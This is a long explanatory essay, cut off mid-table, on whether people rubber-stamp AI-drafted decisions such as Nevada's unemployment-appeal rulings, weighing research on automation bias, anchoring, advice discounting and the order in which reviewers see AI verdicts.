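# Advice discounting, algorithm aversion and selective adherence as evidence against the rubber-stamping of AI drafts

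## What is the rubber-stamp worry, and what would count against it?

In draft review, a person reads a finished AI-written decision, letter or assessment and then approves, edits or rejects it. Public agencies and employers use draft review to gain speed while keeping a person answerable for the result. Critics worry about rubber-stamping, which means approving a draft without scrutiny that could have changed the outcome. But much of the research on how people treat advice, from machines or from each other, finds that they tend to resist it. Most of that research comes from settings other than draft review, and it is not obvious which form of the worry it counts against.

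A caseworker in a benefits office is reviewing an AI-written letter that refuses a man's unemployment claim because he left his job voluntarily. Her agency pays people who leave for a documented medical reason, but the letter doesn't mention the doctor's note on page 14 of his file. She can sign the letter, change it or reject it. If she signs it, she lets a wrong draft stand, which is a missed error. The opposite mistake is a wrong override, in which she changes a correct draft into a wrong decision. This would happen if the next claimant had filed months late with no excuse, the draft correctly refused his claim, and she granted it because she felt sorry for him.

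Two psychological mechanisms could lead her to sign the first letter. In anchoring, the first value or text a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. Because she reads "left voluntarily" before she opens the file, she may treat the doctor's note as an afterthought, whereas a colleague who began with the file would have treated it as central to the case. A trainee's draft could have the same effect, since anchoring doesn't depend on who wrote the letter. Automation bias does depend on the author, because it means following an automated system despite contrary evidence or without looking for such evidence. She might never reach page 14, because nothing in the letter gives her a reason to look for medical evidence. Or she might read the note and sign anyway, assuming that the system has already taken it into account.

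Rubber-stamping and missed errors can occur separately, because rubber-stamping is a lack of scrutiny and a missed error is a flaw in the result. Signing the refusal unread would be rubber-stamping even if the refusal was right and the claimant lost nothing he was owed. If she read every page but had no power to alter the letter, her reading could not change the outcome either. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies a similar test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making. Under the guidance, refusing a benefit counts as a significant decision, and human involvement in it must be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the data behind the decision and have the authority to change it before it reaches the person concerned. Spot checks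 are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

Nevada's employment agency has bought a system that puts its staff in nearly this position. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a Google-run tool processes the record of an appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling. The referee, the state employee who heard the appeal, must then sign it. The draft takes about five minutes and human review can add 10 to 30 more. Without AI, the work takes from ten minutes to several hours. The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times in ten. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use all the documents in a case, which is the caseworker's problem with page 14. The agency's director says the agency has fixed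 both faults.

Officials respond to the worry by saying that referees still make the decisions. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award submission about the project, states that referees keep complete decision-making authority and that the tool only supports them. But having formal authority doesn't show how often referees will use it, and agreeing with the tool takes less work than disagreeing. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee who agrees with the recommendation signs and issues it, while one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

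### The strong version and the weak version

People mean different things by the worry. In the strong version, reviewers approve nearly everything unread. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent made roughly this argument about the appeals tool, citing lawsuits against the health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna over automated denials of medical claims, where doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each denial. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a less extreme case in recruitment. A hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but may reject another candidate in the same process with a click that merely follows a low automated score. A single approval rate for the whole process would hide the difference between the decisions she considers and those she rubber-stamps.

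If the strong version is right, approval rates should be close to 100 percent, and about as high for wrong drafts as for right ones. Reviewers should also be quick, and no slower on hard cases than on easy ones. A high approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 90 percent of the drafts from a system that is right nine times in ten, and a fairly careless reviewer could approve about as many. A better test is to plant errors in some of the drafts and count how many get through. Frequent overriding would refute the strong version, even if many of the overrides were unwise, because a reviewer who changes three drafts in ten is not approving nearly everything.

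In the weak version, reviewers may read, think and sometimes object, but their final decisions still move toward the draft, even where the draft is wrong. If so, reviewers given a wrong draft should decide worse than similar people who work from the file alone. Finding no such gap would refute the weak version. Override counts, however high, cannot show whether the gap exists, because everyone counted has seen a draft. The comparison also separates errors caused by the draft from those reviewers would have made anyway, since some of the caseworkers who sign the wrong refusal would have missed the doctor's note without a draft.

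Colorado's law on automated decisions comes close to presuming the weak version. It applies to technology "that is used to Materially Influence" a consequential decision, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The state's attorney general adopted the detailed rules in November 2026. Under the hiring rule, quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a system's score or recommendation is presumed to have had a material influence if the employer looked at it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, such as how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree. The presumption assigns the burden of proof and isn't evidence of how recruiters behave.

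The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts, is the best current summary of that evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. In aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation, users both overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. The caseworker could make either mistake with the doctor's note. Bengio and colleagues find evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and conclude that the evidence for it in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025. They also cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their text and their own views shifted toward those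 the chatbot suggested.

Bengio and colleagues mostly raise the weak version of the concern, which does not claim that reviewers approve everything unread. They add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. In one experiment they describe, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The finding about effort bears directly on Nevada's procedure. A referee who can agree with a signature but must rewrite the document to disagree faces the same kind of difference in effort, but the experiment gives no rate that would apply to appeals.

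Whoever accepts the strong version is more or less bound to accept the weak one, since reviewers who sign everything will sign the wrong drafts along with the rest. The reverse does not follow, and an experiment with real caseworkers illustrates why. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and gave each of them 45 multiple-choice questions on the rules for food stamps. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions would be right and which wrong. For 35 questions they could compare accuracy under all three conditions:

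| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These results count against the strong version of the worry. Caseworkers who were shown a correct suggestion still answered wrongly 27 percent of the time, so they must have rejected it in those cases. They reported following the chatbot about 70 percent of the time. The results do support the weak version, because a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 38 to 18.5 percent. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where three in four answers would have been right without a suggestion, although that figure comes from only four questions. Caseworkers also agreed no more with good chatbots than with bad ones. Gosciak and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate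 people thought their chatbot was and how accurate it had been.

Response times are harder to interpret. The median was 37 seconds a question with suggestions and 38 without, so the caseworkers do not appear to have clicked through without reading. But the suggestions appeared on screen gradually, which may have slowed people down. More importantly, these caseworkers had to choose an answer themselves, whereas a referee reviewing a draft receives a complete ruling that needs only a signature. So the experiment shows that the weak version can be true where the strong one is false, but it does not rule out the strong version for finished drafts.

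### Three findings that seem to point the other way

Psychologists often study advice with the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. People usually show egocentric discounting, giving their own opinion more weight than equally good or better advice. Other experiments have found algorithm aversion, a preference for a human forecaster over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, especially after people have seen the algorithm err. Research on officials and other decision-makers has also found selective adherence, the tendency to follow a recommendation more often when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief.

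People like this seem unlikely to simply sign what a machine gives them, but some experiments have found the opposite of aversion. In these cases of algorithm appreciation, people give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Selective adherence is also only partly reassuring. Suppose the caseworker examines most refusals closely but accepts them with little scrutiny for one kind of claimant. Her overall record would look nothing like rubber-stamping, yet the errors she missed would fall on one group. These errors would be systematic, meaning that they go in the same direction across many cases and so do not average out.

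Discounting has a standard measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it outright. Here is an example adapted from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), with the numbers in dollars. Suppose the caseworker first puts a claimant's weekly benefit at $150, an adviser says $163, and she settles on $155. She has moved $5 of a possible $13, so the weight is 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38. Her final figure is an average of the two numbers, with 38 percent of the weight on the adviser's and 62 percent on her own.

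The mean weight given to advice in such experiments is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. A mean that low doesn't rule out rubber-stamping, because it averages over people who behave very differently. Himmelstein and Budescu stress that responses tend to fall into three clusters: ignoring the advice, compromising and adopting it whole. If 75 of 100 reviewers ignored the advice and 25 adopted it unchanged, the mean weight would be 0.25, even though a quarter of the reviewers would be rubber-stamping, as the critics fear.

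Advice can also cause errors when it is given little weight. If the correct benefit was 150 dollars and the advice of 163 was a mistake, the caseworker who ends at 155 has discounted the advice heavily but is still wrong by 5 dollars because of it. The formula also requires a first estimate, which draft review often lacks. The caseworker with the refusal letter on her screen never wrote down what she thought of the claim before she read the letter, and perhaps had not thought about it at all.

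We therefore need to check whether low average trust and frequent overriding each refute the strong version of the worry, the weak version, both or neither.

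## How much do people discount advice, and why?

The usual average weights of 0.2 to 0.3 come largely from experiments in which university students estimated facts for small cash bonuses. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight of advice in three studies and what people would pay for advice in a fourth. In the first study, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events and could earn a bonus for accuracy. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) reports that their mean weight of advice was 0.29.

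Yaniv (2004) used a very similar procedure with 30 students in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. In the first round, a computer asked 15 questions about dates, such as when the Suez Canal opened. Students typed a best estimate, along with a low and a high figure that should enclose the true date with 95 percent probability. In the second round, the computer repeated each question and showed the student's earlier answer, say 1905, beside the answer of "advisor K", say 1830. The student then typed a final estimate. The computer drew each advisor's answer at random from 50 that other participants had given in an earlier study. Students never saw the correct dates. They earned one shekel, then worth about 30 US cents, for every final estimate that was more accurate than average, so ignoring useful advice cost them money.

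A student who settles on 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's answer, a weight of 0.27. That was also the mean weight in the study, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The canal opened in 1869, so the advice would have improved this student's answer, but by less than it could have. The student's final answer is 16 years off, whereas the midpoint of the two original answers is less than two years off.

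Yaniv's students knew nothing about how good their advisers were. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) varied the experience of both the advisers and the people they advised. They gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task, then offered them advice and stopped telling them how accurate they had been. According to Yaniv, people moved about 20 to 30 percent of the way toward the advice. They took more from advisers more experienced than themselves, but even experienced people took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer explained the use of novices' advice as a reluctance to reject help completely.

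Experienced people also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer argue that they wanted to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious. If caseworkers in a benefits office have the same motive, they may rely most on the draft in the cases with the most at stake, even if they give drafts little weight on average.

In a meta-analysis of 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, Bailey and colleagues found a mean weight of 0.39, which is higher than the average in the older studies. Weights varied widely between samples. German students guessing calories gave advice a weight of 0.11, while German children under five deciding how much to feed some animals gave it 0.75. In five samples of working professionals, one of them made up of auditors, the weight ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, so professionals discount advice too. The pooled mean may be somewhat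 too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights are missing from the literature, and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as a zero, which raises the average.

The best predictor of the weight people gave advice was what they had heard about the adviser. They moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when the adviser sounded like a good source. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people respond to the apparent quality of advice and not to its accuracy. Their evidence on accuracy is weaker, because they could code it for only 35 percent of their results and left it out of the analysis that separated the effects of the predictors. But that part of their conclusion fits the Los Angeles caseworkers, whose impressions of their chatbot's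 accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

The kind of question mattered too. With a neutral adviser, people moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts and ratings. Whether a claimant had a good enough reason to leave a job is often a matter of judgment, so the low weights from trivia questions may understate how far a draft would move the caseworker.

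### Why one half is the benchmark

Calling these weights too low requires a standard. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive one for two people whose errors are independent and do not lean high or low. Let J be the variance of the judge's errors, meaning their average squared size, and let A be the variance of the adviser's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final estimate has an error variance of

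(1 − w)² × J + w² × A

and this is smallest when

w = J ÷ (J + A)

If the two people are equally good, J equals A and the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which halves the error variance because their errors partly cancel. If the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, the best weight is 0.75. If the adviser's is three times the judge's, the best weight is 0.25, so the weights in the older studies would be about right for people whose advisers were much worse than they were. But Yaniv's advisers came from the same sort of student population as the people they advised, and nobody had a reason to think them worse.

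However, giving advice moderately less weight than is optimal reduces accuracy only slightly. At a weight of 0.39 with an equally good adviser, 52 percent of the original error variance remains, compared with 50 percent at the optimal weight. At Yaniv's mean of 0.27, 61 percent remains. These figures assume that everyone moves toward the advice by the average amount, but actual shifts vary.

### What the average hides

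Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people use two basic strategies to combine two estimates, choosing one outright or averaging them. In their four experiments, as Bednarik and Schultze report them, people chose one estimate in close to half of all cases, averaged in about 20 percent, and weighted the two unequally in the remaining 30-plus percent. Averaging was usually more effective. When two estimates are independent, averaging them is more accurate than even always knowing and choosing the better judge's estimate, unless the worse judge's error variance is more than three times as large.

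The table applies the formula to groups of 100 people with equally good advisers. It assumes that those who choose between estimates cannot tell which is better.

| Response to the advice | Mean weight | Error variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 ignore it | 0 | 100% |
| 61 ignore it and 39 adopt it | 0.39 | 100% |
| All 100 move 39 percent of the way | 0.39 | 52% |
| All 100 average | 0.5 | 50% |

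So a mean weight of 0.39 can come from people who get almost all the benefit of the advice or from people who get none. People who adopt the advice outright replace their own errors with the adviser's.

The mixture also changes what it means for people to underweight advice. Suppose people ignore the advice in 40 of 100 responses, adopt it in 10 and move 40 percent of the way toward it in 50. The mean weight is 0.30, a typical figure for egocentric discounting, but the mean among the 60 responses that use the advice is 0.5. It would be misleading to say that people in general give this advice too little weight, because the low mean comes from the 40 responses in which they gave it none. Himmelstein and Budescu make the same point about real data, where zeros heavily influence the mean.

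Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was relatively rare, but the rates varied by study, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. Full adoption most resembles signing a draft unchanged, so its low rate is some evidence against the strong version of the rubber-stamp worry. But everyone in these studies had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so they had to give up that answer to adopt it.

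### Why people hold back

Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know their own reasons for an opinion but not their adviser's. The student who guessed 1905 may remember something about steamships or the British Empire, but is given no reasons for the adviser's answer of 1830. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, because they have more reasons of their own, and Yaniv found that they do. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, cite other experiments in which people relied more on advice when they said they knew little or when the task was hard.

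Hütter and Ache also gave people a chance to reduce the imbalance. Students estimated the calories in a dish, saw someone else's estimate and could then request as many further estimates as they liked. In an experiment where the advisers largely agreed with one another, students looked at about nine estimates when the advice was far from their own. The more they looked at, the more weight they gave the advice, as the explanation predicts. But the average weight was only 0.40, 0.39 lower than if they had counted every estimate equally, including their own. The test is indirect because students saw the estimates but not the reasons for them.

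People may also overrate themselves. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, someone who wrongly believes that an equally good adviser has three times their own error variance will give the advice a weight of 0.25, in the middle of the usual range. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that discounting depends on people's confidence in their first answer combined with a lack of trust in the advice. But that confidence could itself come from having their own reasons at hand, so the finding doesn't settle why people discount advice.

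Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, directly compared the two explanations, access to reasons and an inflated view of oneself. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though the feedback on past accuracy was identical. Neither explanation adequately accounted for why people overweighted their own estimates, so owning one of the estimates seems to matter in some further way. Discounting may therefore fail to protect draft review when a caseworker reads the draft first, because she may not have an estimate of her own to defend.

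A third explanation is that caution is useful. The commentary *Decision-making for a social world* points out that other people may try to mislead us, while our own minds work for our good. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery used simulations to test whether such caution could evolve. Each simulated population has 1,000 agents and runs for 100 generations. An agent makes 60 estimates in its lifetime, each time combining its own estimate with another agent's using a fixed weight. Agents with smaller errors tend to have more offspring, which inherit the parent's weight with an occasional small mutation.

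When all the advice is honest and as good as the agents' own estimates, agents in longer runs come to weight the two equally. In one scenario, Jaquiery made advisers occasionally give an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. Doing this only 0.6 to 0.9 percent of the time lowered the average weight on advice to between 0.2 and 0.3, close to the weight people gave advice in the experiments. Making the advice about 30 percent noisier had a similar effect. Discounting evolved even among equally able and honest agents if some expressed confidence on a different scale from others.

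These results make it plausible that people bring a habit of caution into the laboratory, where it costs them money because the advice is harmless. They do not establish that human discounting began this way. The simulated agents are also unusually easy to fool, since they cannot detect absurd answers or learn which advisers to avoid. Jaquiery accepts that more believable misleading advice would have to be more common to have the same effect.

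There is also some evidence from people. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery had participants estimate dates with the help of two advisers whose answers came from the same random process. Jaquiery told them that one adviser would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes steer them away from the correct answer. Participants also rated the honesty of each piece of advice. When they rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted adviser and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. Only 17 people remained after exclusions, although an earlier study with the same design found the same result.

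The participants' suspicion therefore depended on a label unrelated to the quality of the advice. Even when they trusted the advice, they gave it less weight than it deserved. Their first estimates were off by 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, which by Bednarik and Schultze's formula would justify giving the advice a weight of roughly 0.85. If an agency warns its staff about faulty drafts, reviewers might similarly trust every draft a little less without getting better at finding the faulty ones.

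### Near and distant advice

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. Yaniv sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, and found that the weight fell as the distance grew. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argued that three broad categories could hide a more complicated pattern. They treated distance as a continuous scale in six experiments, and found that people gave less weight to very close and very distant advice than to advice in between. When the advice was close, people were much more likely to keep their first answer, perhaps because they saw the two numbers as practically the same.

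Distant advice can have a larger effect even though people give it less weight. Schultze and colleagues found that the absolute shift kept growing with distance, even as it became a smaller share of the gap. This contradicts an older theory, borrowed from research on attitude change, which predicts that beyond a certain distance the absolute shift will shrink too. Suppose the caseworker has correctly worked out a weekly benefit of $150. If the draft gives $160 and she weights it at 0.4, she ends up $4 too high. If it gives $250 and she weights it at only 0.2, she ends up $20 too high, unless the odd figure prompts her to recheck the file.

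Schultze and colleagues also found that close advice made people more confident in their answers, even when they didn't change them. The weight of advice misses this effect because it measures only how much people change their answers. If the caseworker overlooks the doctor's note on page 14 and then reads a draft that also leaves it out, her conclusion will not change. By this measure, the draft will appear to have had no influence on her, even though it may have made her too confident to look through the file again.

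### Discounting without checking

A low weight is not necessarily a sign of scrutiny. Yaniv's students had almost nothing to scrutinise. With no file to open and no reasons from the adviser, they could only compare the advice with what they already remembered. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could tell good advice from poor to some extent, yet according to Yaniv they tended to discount both.

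In a hypothetical example, three caseworkers each calculate ten benefits and then see the AI's figures. In seven cases the caseworker's own figure is right and the AI's is wrong, and in the other three it is the reverse. The first caseworker goes back to the file each time, keeps her seven correct figures and adopts the AI's three. Her mean weight of advice is 0.3, and all ten of her final figures are right. The second never opens the file and moves 30 percent of the way to the AI's figure every time. Her mean weight is also 0.3, but all ten of her final figures are wrong. The third ignores the AI, so her weight is 0, and she gets seven figures right without having checked anything.

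Their supervisor could tell them apart by calculating the weight separately for correct and incorrect advice. The careful caseworker gives the AI's advice a weight of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Whether the advice is right or wrong, the colleague who always compromises gives it 0.3 and the stubborn one gives it 0.

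## Do people still discount a draft they read before forming a view?

The supervisor can make that comparison only because all three caseworkers worked out a benefit before they saw the AI's figure. In draft review, the AI's figure usually comes first. Suppose a draft puts a weekly benefit at $163 and a caseworker changes it to $160. If she would have reached $159 on her own, she moved $1 of a possible $4 towards the draft, a weight of 0.25, which is ordinary discounting. If she would have reached $140, she moved $20 of a possible $23, a weight of 0.87. Her edit is the same in both cases, so nobody can calculate the weight of advice from it.

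Her agency could ask her for a figure before she reads the draft, but then she would have her own opinion to defend, which may be why people discount advice. To test this, researchers need a measure that works for people who have seen only the draft.

### Measuring a draft's pull without a first estimate

The usual substitute compares two groups. Researchers show one group a high value and the other a low value, ask both the same question, and calculate:

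pull = (average answer of the high group − average answer of the low group) ÷ (high value − low value)

A pull of 0 means the value people saw made no difference to the average answer, and a pull of 1 means the two average answers differed by as much as the two values.

Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* describes the classic anchoring experiment, in which people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated a percentage. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25 percent, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45 percent. The 20-point difference between their answers is 0.36 of the 55-point difference between the wheel numbers. People give real advice an average weight of 0.39, so an uninformative number influenced them about as much as advice usually does.

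The two figures are comparable because, under some assumptions, they estimate the same thing. Suppose everyone has a private view, p, and moves a share w of the way from it to the value on the screen. Each answer is then

(1 − w) × p + w × value shown

If people are assigned to the two groups at random, the average private view should be about the same in both. Subtracting the low group's average answer from the high group's therefore cancels the private views and leaves w × (high value − low value). Dividing by the gap between the values gives w, without anyone having to state a private view. But this assumes that people give both values the same weight, and they tend to give less weight to advice far from their own view. Two implausible values may therefore produce a lower w than two plausible ones.

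The method also works for decisions with two outcomes. An agency could give half its caseworkers a draft that refuses a claim and the other half a draft that grants the same claim. If 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second refuse the claim, the pull is 0.30, and at least 30 in every 100 decisions depended on the draft. By the same reasoning, more than half of the Los Angeles caseworkers' answers depended on whether the suggestion they saw was correct or wrong.

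A strong pull toward an anchor can be reasonable. Collins points out that many anchors are sensible starting points, such as the sale price of a three-bedroom house when someone is bidding for the four-bedroom house next door. A draft from a system that is right nine times in ten is also a good starting point. We therefore need to know how good the draft was, as well as how far it influenced people, to judge whether they should have let it.

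### Do people form a view without being asked?

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared judges who saw advice before deciding with judges who saw it afterwards. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, prevented some people from forming a view at all.

In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half saw the name of each food, typed an estimate and then saw five estimates from other people. The other half, the "blindfolded" students, saw only a code, such as "D", and six estimates from people who had known what the food was. The first group kept their own initial answer in 52.5 percent of cases. The blindfolded students, who had no answer of their own, adopted the first estimate on the list in only 12.3 percent. Their average error was also smaller,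 at 66 calories compared with 76, because they weighted the six estimates more evenly.

This seems to show that discounting disappears when people have no opinion to defend, but one group had both known the food and typed a first answer, while the other had done neither. In a second study, 89 people saw six estimates and gave one final figure, without typing a first answer. The only difference was whether they knew the name of the food. Those who knew it still gave figures much further from the average of the advice (69 calories away, against 43 for the others), and their errors were again larger. Knowing the name seems to have been enough for people to form a private view and favour the advice that agreed with it.

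Some discounting could therefore survive in draft review. A caseworker who knows that a man walked out of his job may have a hunch about his claim before she finishes the letter, even if nobody asks her for one. But she may also read the letter before she knows anything about the case. A third study, with 92 people, is closer to that situation. The blindfolded group first made an estimate from five pieces of advice, without knowing what the food was. They then learned its name and could revise their estimate, which they did about 80 percent of the time.

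Their answers were 36 calories from the average advice before the name appeared and 58 calories away afterwards, compared with 69 for people who had known the name from the start. Once they had a basis for their own estimate, they closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups. A caseworker who reads the letter before the file might similarly discount the letter, but less than a colleague who began with the file.

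Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel recommend suspending judgment in this way because it made people more accurate. Even after learning the name, the blindfolded group had an average error of 66 calories, against 78 for the others. But the participants had five separate estimates to combine, and errors in separate estimates partly cancel. A caseworker has only one draft, and if it leaves out the doctor's note, giving it more weight makes her more likely to repeat the omission.

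In the third study, people's confidence rose from 44 to 60 percent when they learned the name of the food, but their accuracy did not improve. Opening the file after reading the letter could likewise make the caseworker feel that she has checked the letter, whether or not she has found anything.

### Pulled towards bad advice, pushed away from good advice

Having a first opinion doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which people saw advice after being told it was useless. They still moved towards it. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice, and this unintended effect did not depend on how good the advice was.

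Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, compared real advice with arbitrary numbers in four more experiments. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than real advice, but the numbers still influenced their judgments. It made no difference whether the source was a person or a computer. If that holds for drafts, telling reviewers that a machine wrote the letter won't stop it from influencing them.

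These results are compatible with egocentric discounting. Someone who always moves 20 percent of the way toward an adviser's estimate gives too little weight to an equally good adviser and too much to a useless one. One experiment would count this habit as discounting and the other as gullibility. The caseworker could therefore undervalue her agency's good drafts and still adopt some of the errors in its bad ones.

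The clearest evidence that people can resist advice they see first comes from *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015). Its five studies compared people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who made an independent guess and revised it after seeing the advice. The first group gave fewer answers close to the advice. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect.

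The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the studies. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could earn a small bonus for coming within three years. Half of them saw the advice before the photo. The advice was always the median guess of a separate group, so it was sensible. People who saw it first trusted it less and tended to settle a little above or below it. People who guessed first were reassured when the advice was close to their own guess and tended to ignore it when it was far away.

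In another of the five studies, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues, which suggests that pushing away can involve some scrutiny. This is encouraging for draft review, because caseworkers who look for additional evidence are the most likely to reach page 14.

But the result changed when the advice was bad. In an experiment with 1,232 people, some participants received the highest or lowest estimates from another group, so they might be told that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw this advice before making their own estimate stayed too close to it, even when it was implausible. People who guessed first were less affected by the bad advice and didn't move their estimates away from the good advice, so they were more accurate overall. Both groups still did better than people who received no advice.

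A single process could produce both results. People may start from the number they see, look for reasons to change it, and stop once they reach an answer that seems reasonable. Suppose the man in the photo is 40. Someone shown the correct age may notice his grey hair and answer 43, or notice his smooth skin and answer 37. Someone shown 60 may come down to 50 and stop, which is a large correction but still leaves an error of ten years.

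Because the group-difference measure compares averages, it would largely miss the push-away effect: answers of 37 and 43 average 40. It would still detect the pull of an extreme number. This helps explain how some studies can find that people resist advice while others find that they can't avoid its influence.

This would be bad for an agency, because reviewers would change correct drafts needlessly and badly wrong ones too little. However, a refusal can't be adjusted by degrees the way an age estimate can. Caseworkers who resist a correct refusal may only reword the letter, which would add edits without changing outcomes.

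### Judging before or after the AI

In the experiments so far, the advice was a bare number. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, designed an experiment closer to draft review. They modelled it on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see the system's rating before they confirm or modify it, and they disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time.

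In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. In each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They also saw a verdict from a fictitious AI, which rated the probability of guilt as high or low. One group saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment once the verdict was no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or modified the AI's verdict. The AI was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

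In that third case, where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66 percent of those who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 37 percent of those who had. Seeing the verdict therefore lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points, even though everyone had already read the witness statements. A caseworker who reads the letter before opening the file has less evidence in mind to help them resist it.

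In the confirm-or-modify step, people could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, so anyone who neither accepted the AI's mistaken verdict nor corrected it must have chosen "medium".

| Response to the AI's wrong verdict | AI first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 20% | 14% |
| Changed it to "medium" | 46% | 43% |
| Corrected it | 34% | 43% |

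Few people simply accepted the AI's verdict, which is evidence against the strong version of the rubber-stamping worry. But nearly half corrected it only halfway. If all the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI rated guilt as likely, someone who chose "medium" overrode the AI but still got the case wrong. An agency that counted overrides would record that answer as a success for human review.

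Giving a judgment first helped less than the researchers had hoped. Of the 74 people who did so, 49 were right before they saw the AI's wrong verdict and only 32 afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer. The table shows a small advantage for this group, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments give more support for judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues on the carbohydrates in meals, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, although some still did. The format of Agudo's experiment may explain part of the difference, because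 participants finished by modifying the AI's verdict. This made the AI's verdict their starting point even though they had already formed their own.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, allows a rough calculation of the AI's pull. The witness statements were clearer this time, the AI was wrong in three cases, and people gave their own judgment of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the average judgments:

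| Witnesses pointed to | After the AI said "low" | After the AI said "high" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | 16.9 | 28.2 | 11.3 |
| Guilt | 70.8 | 81.3 | 10.5 |

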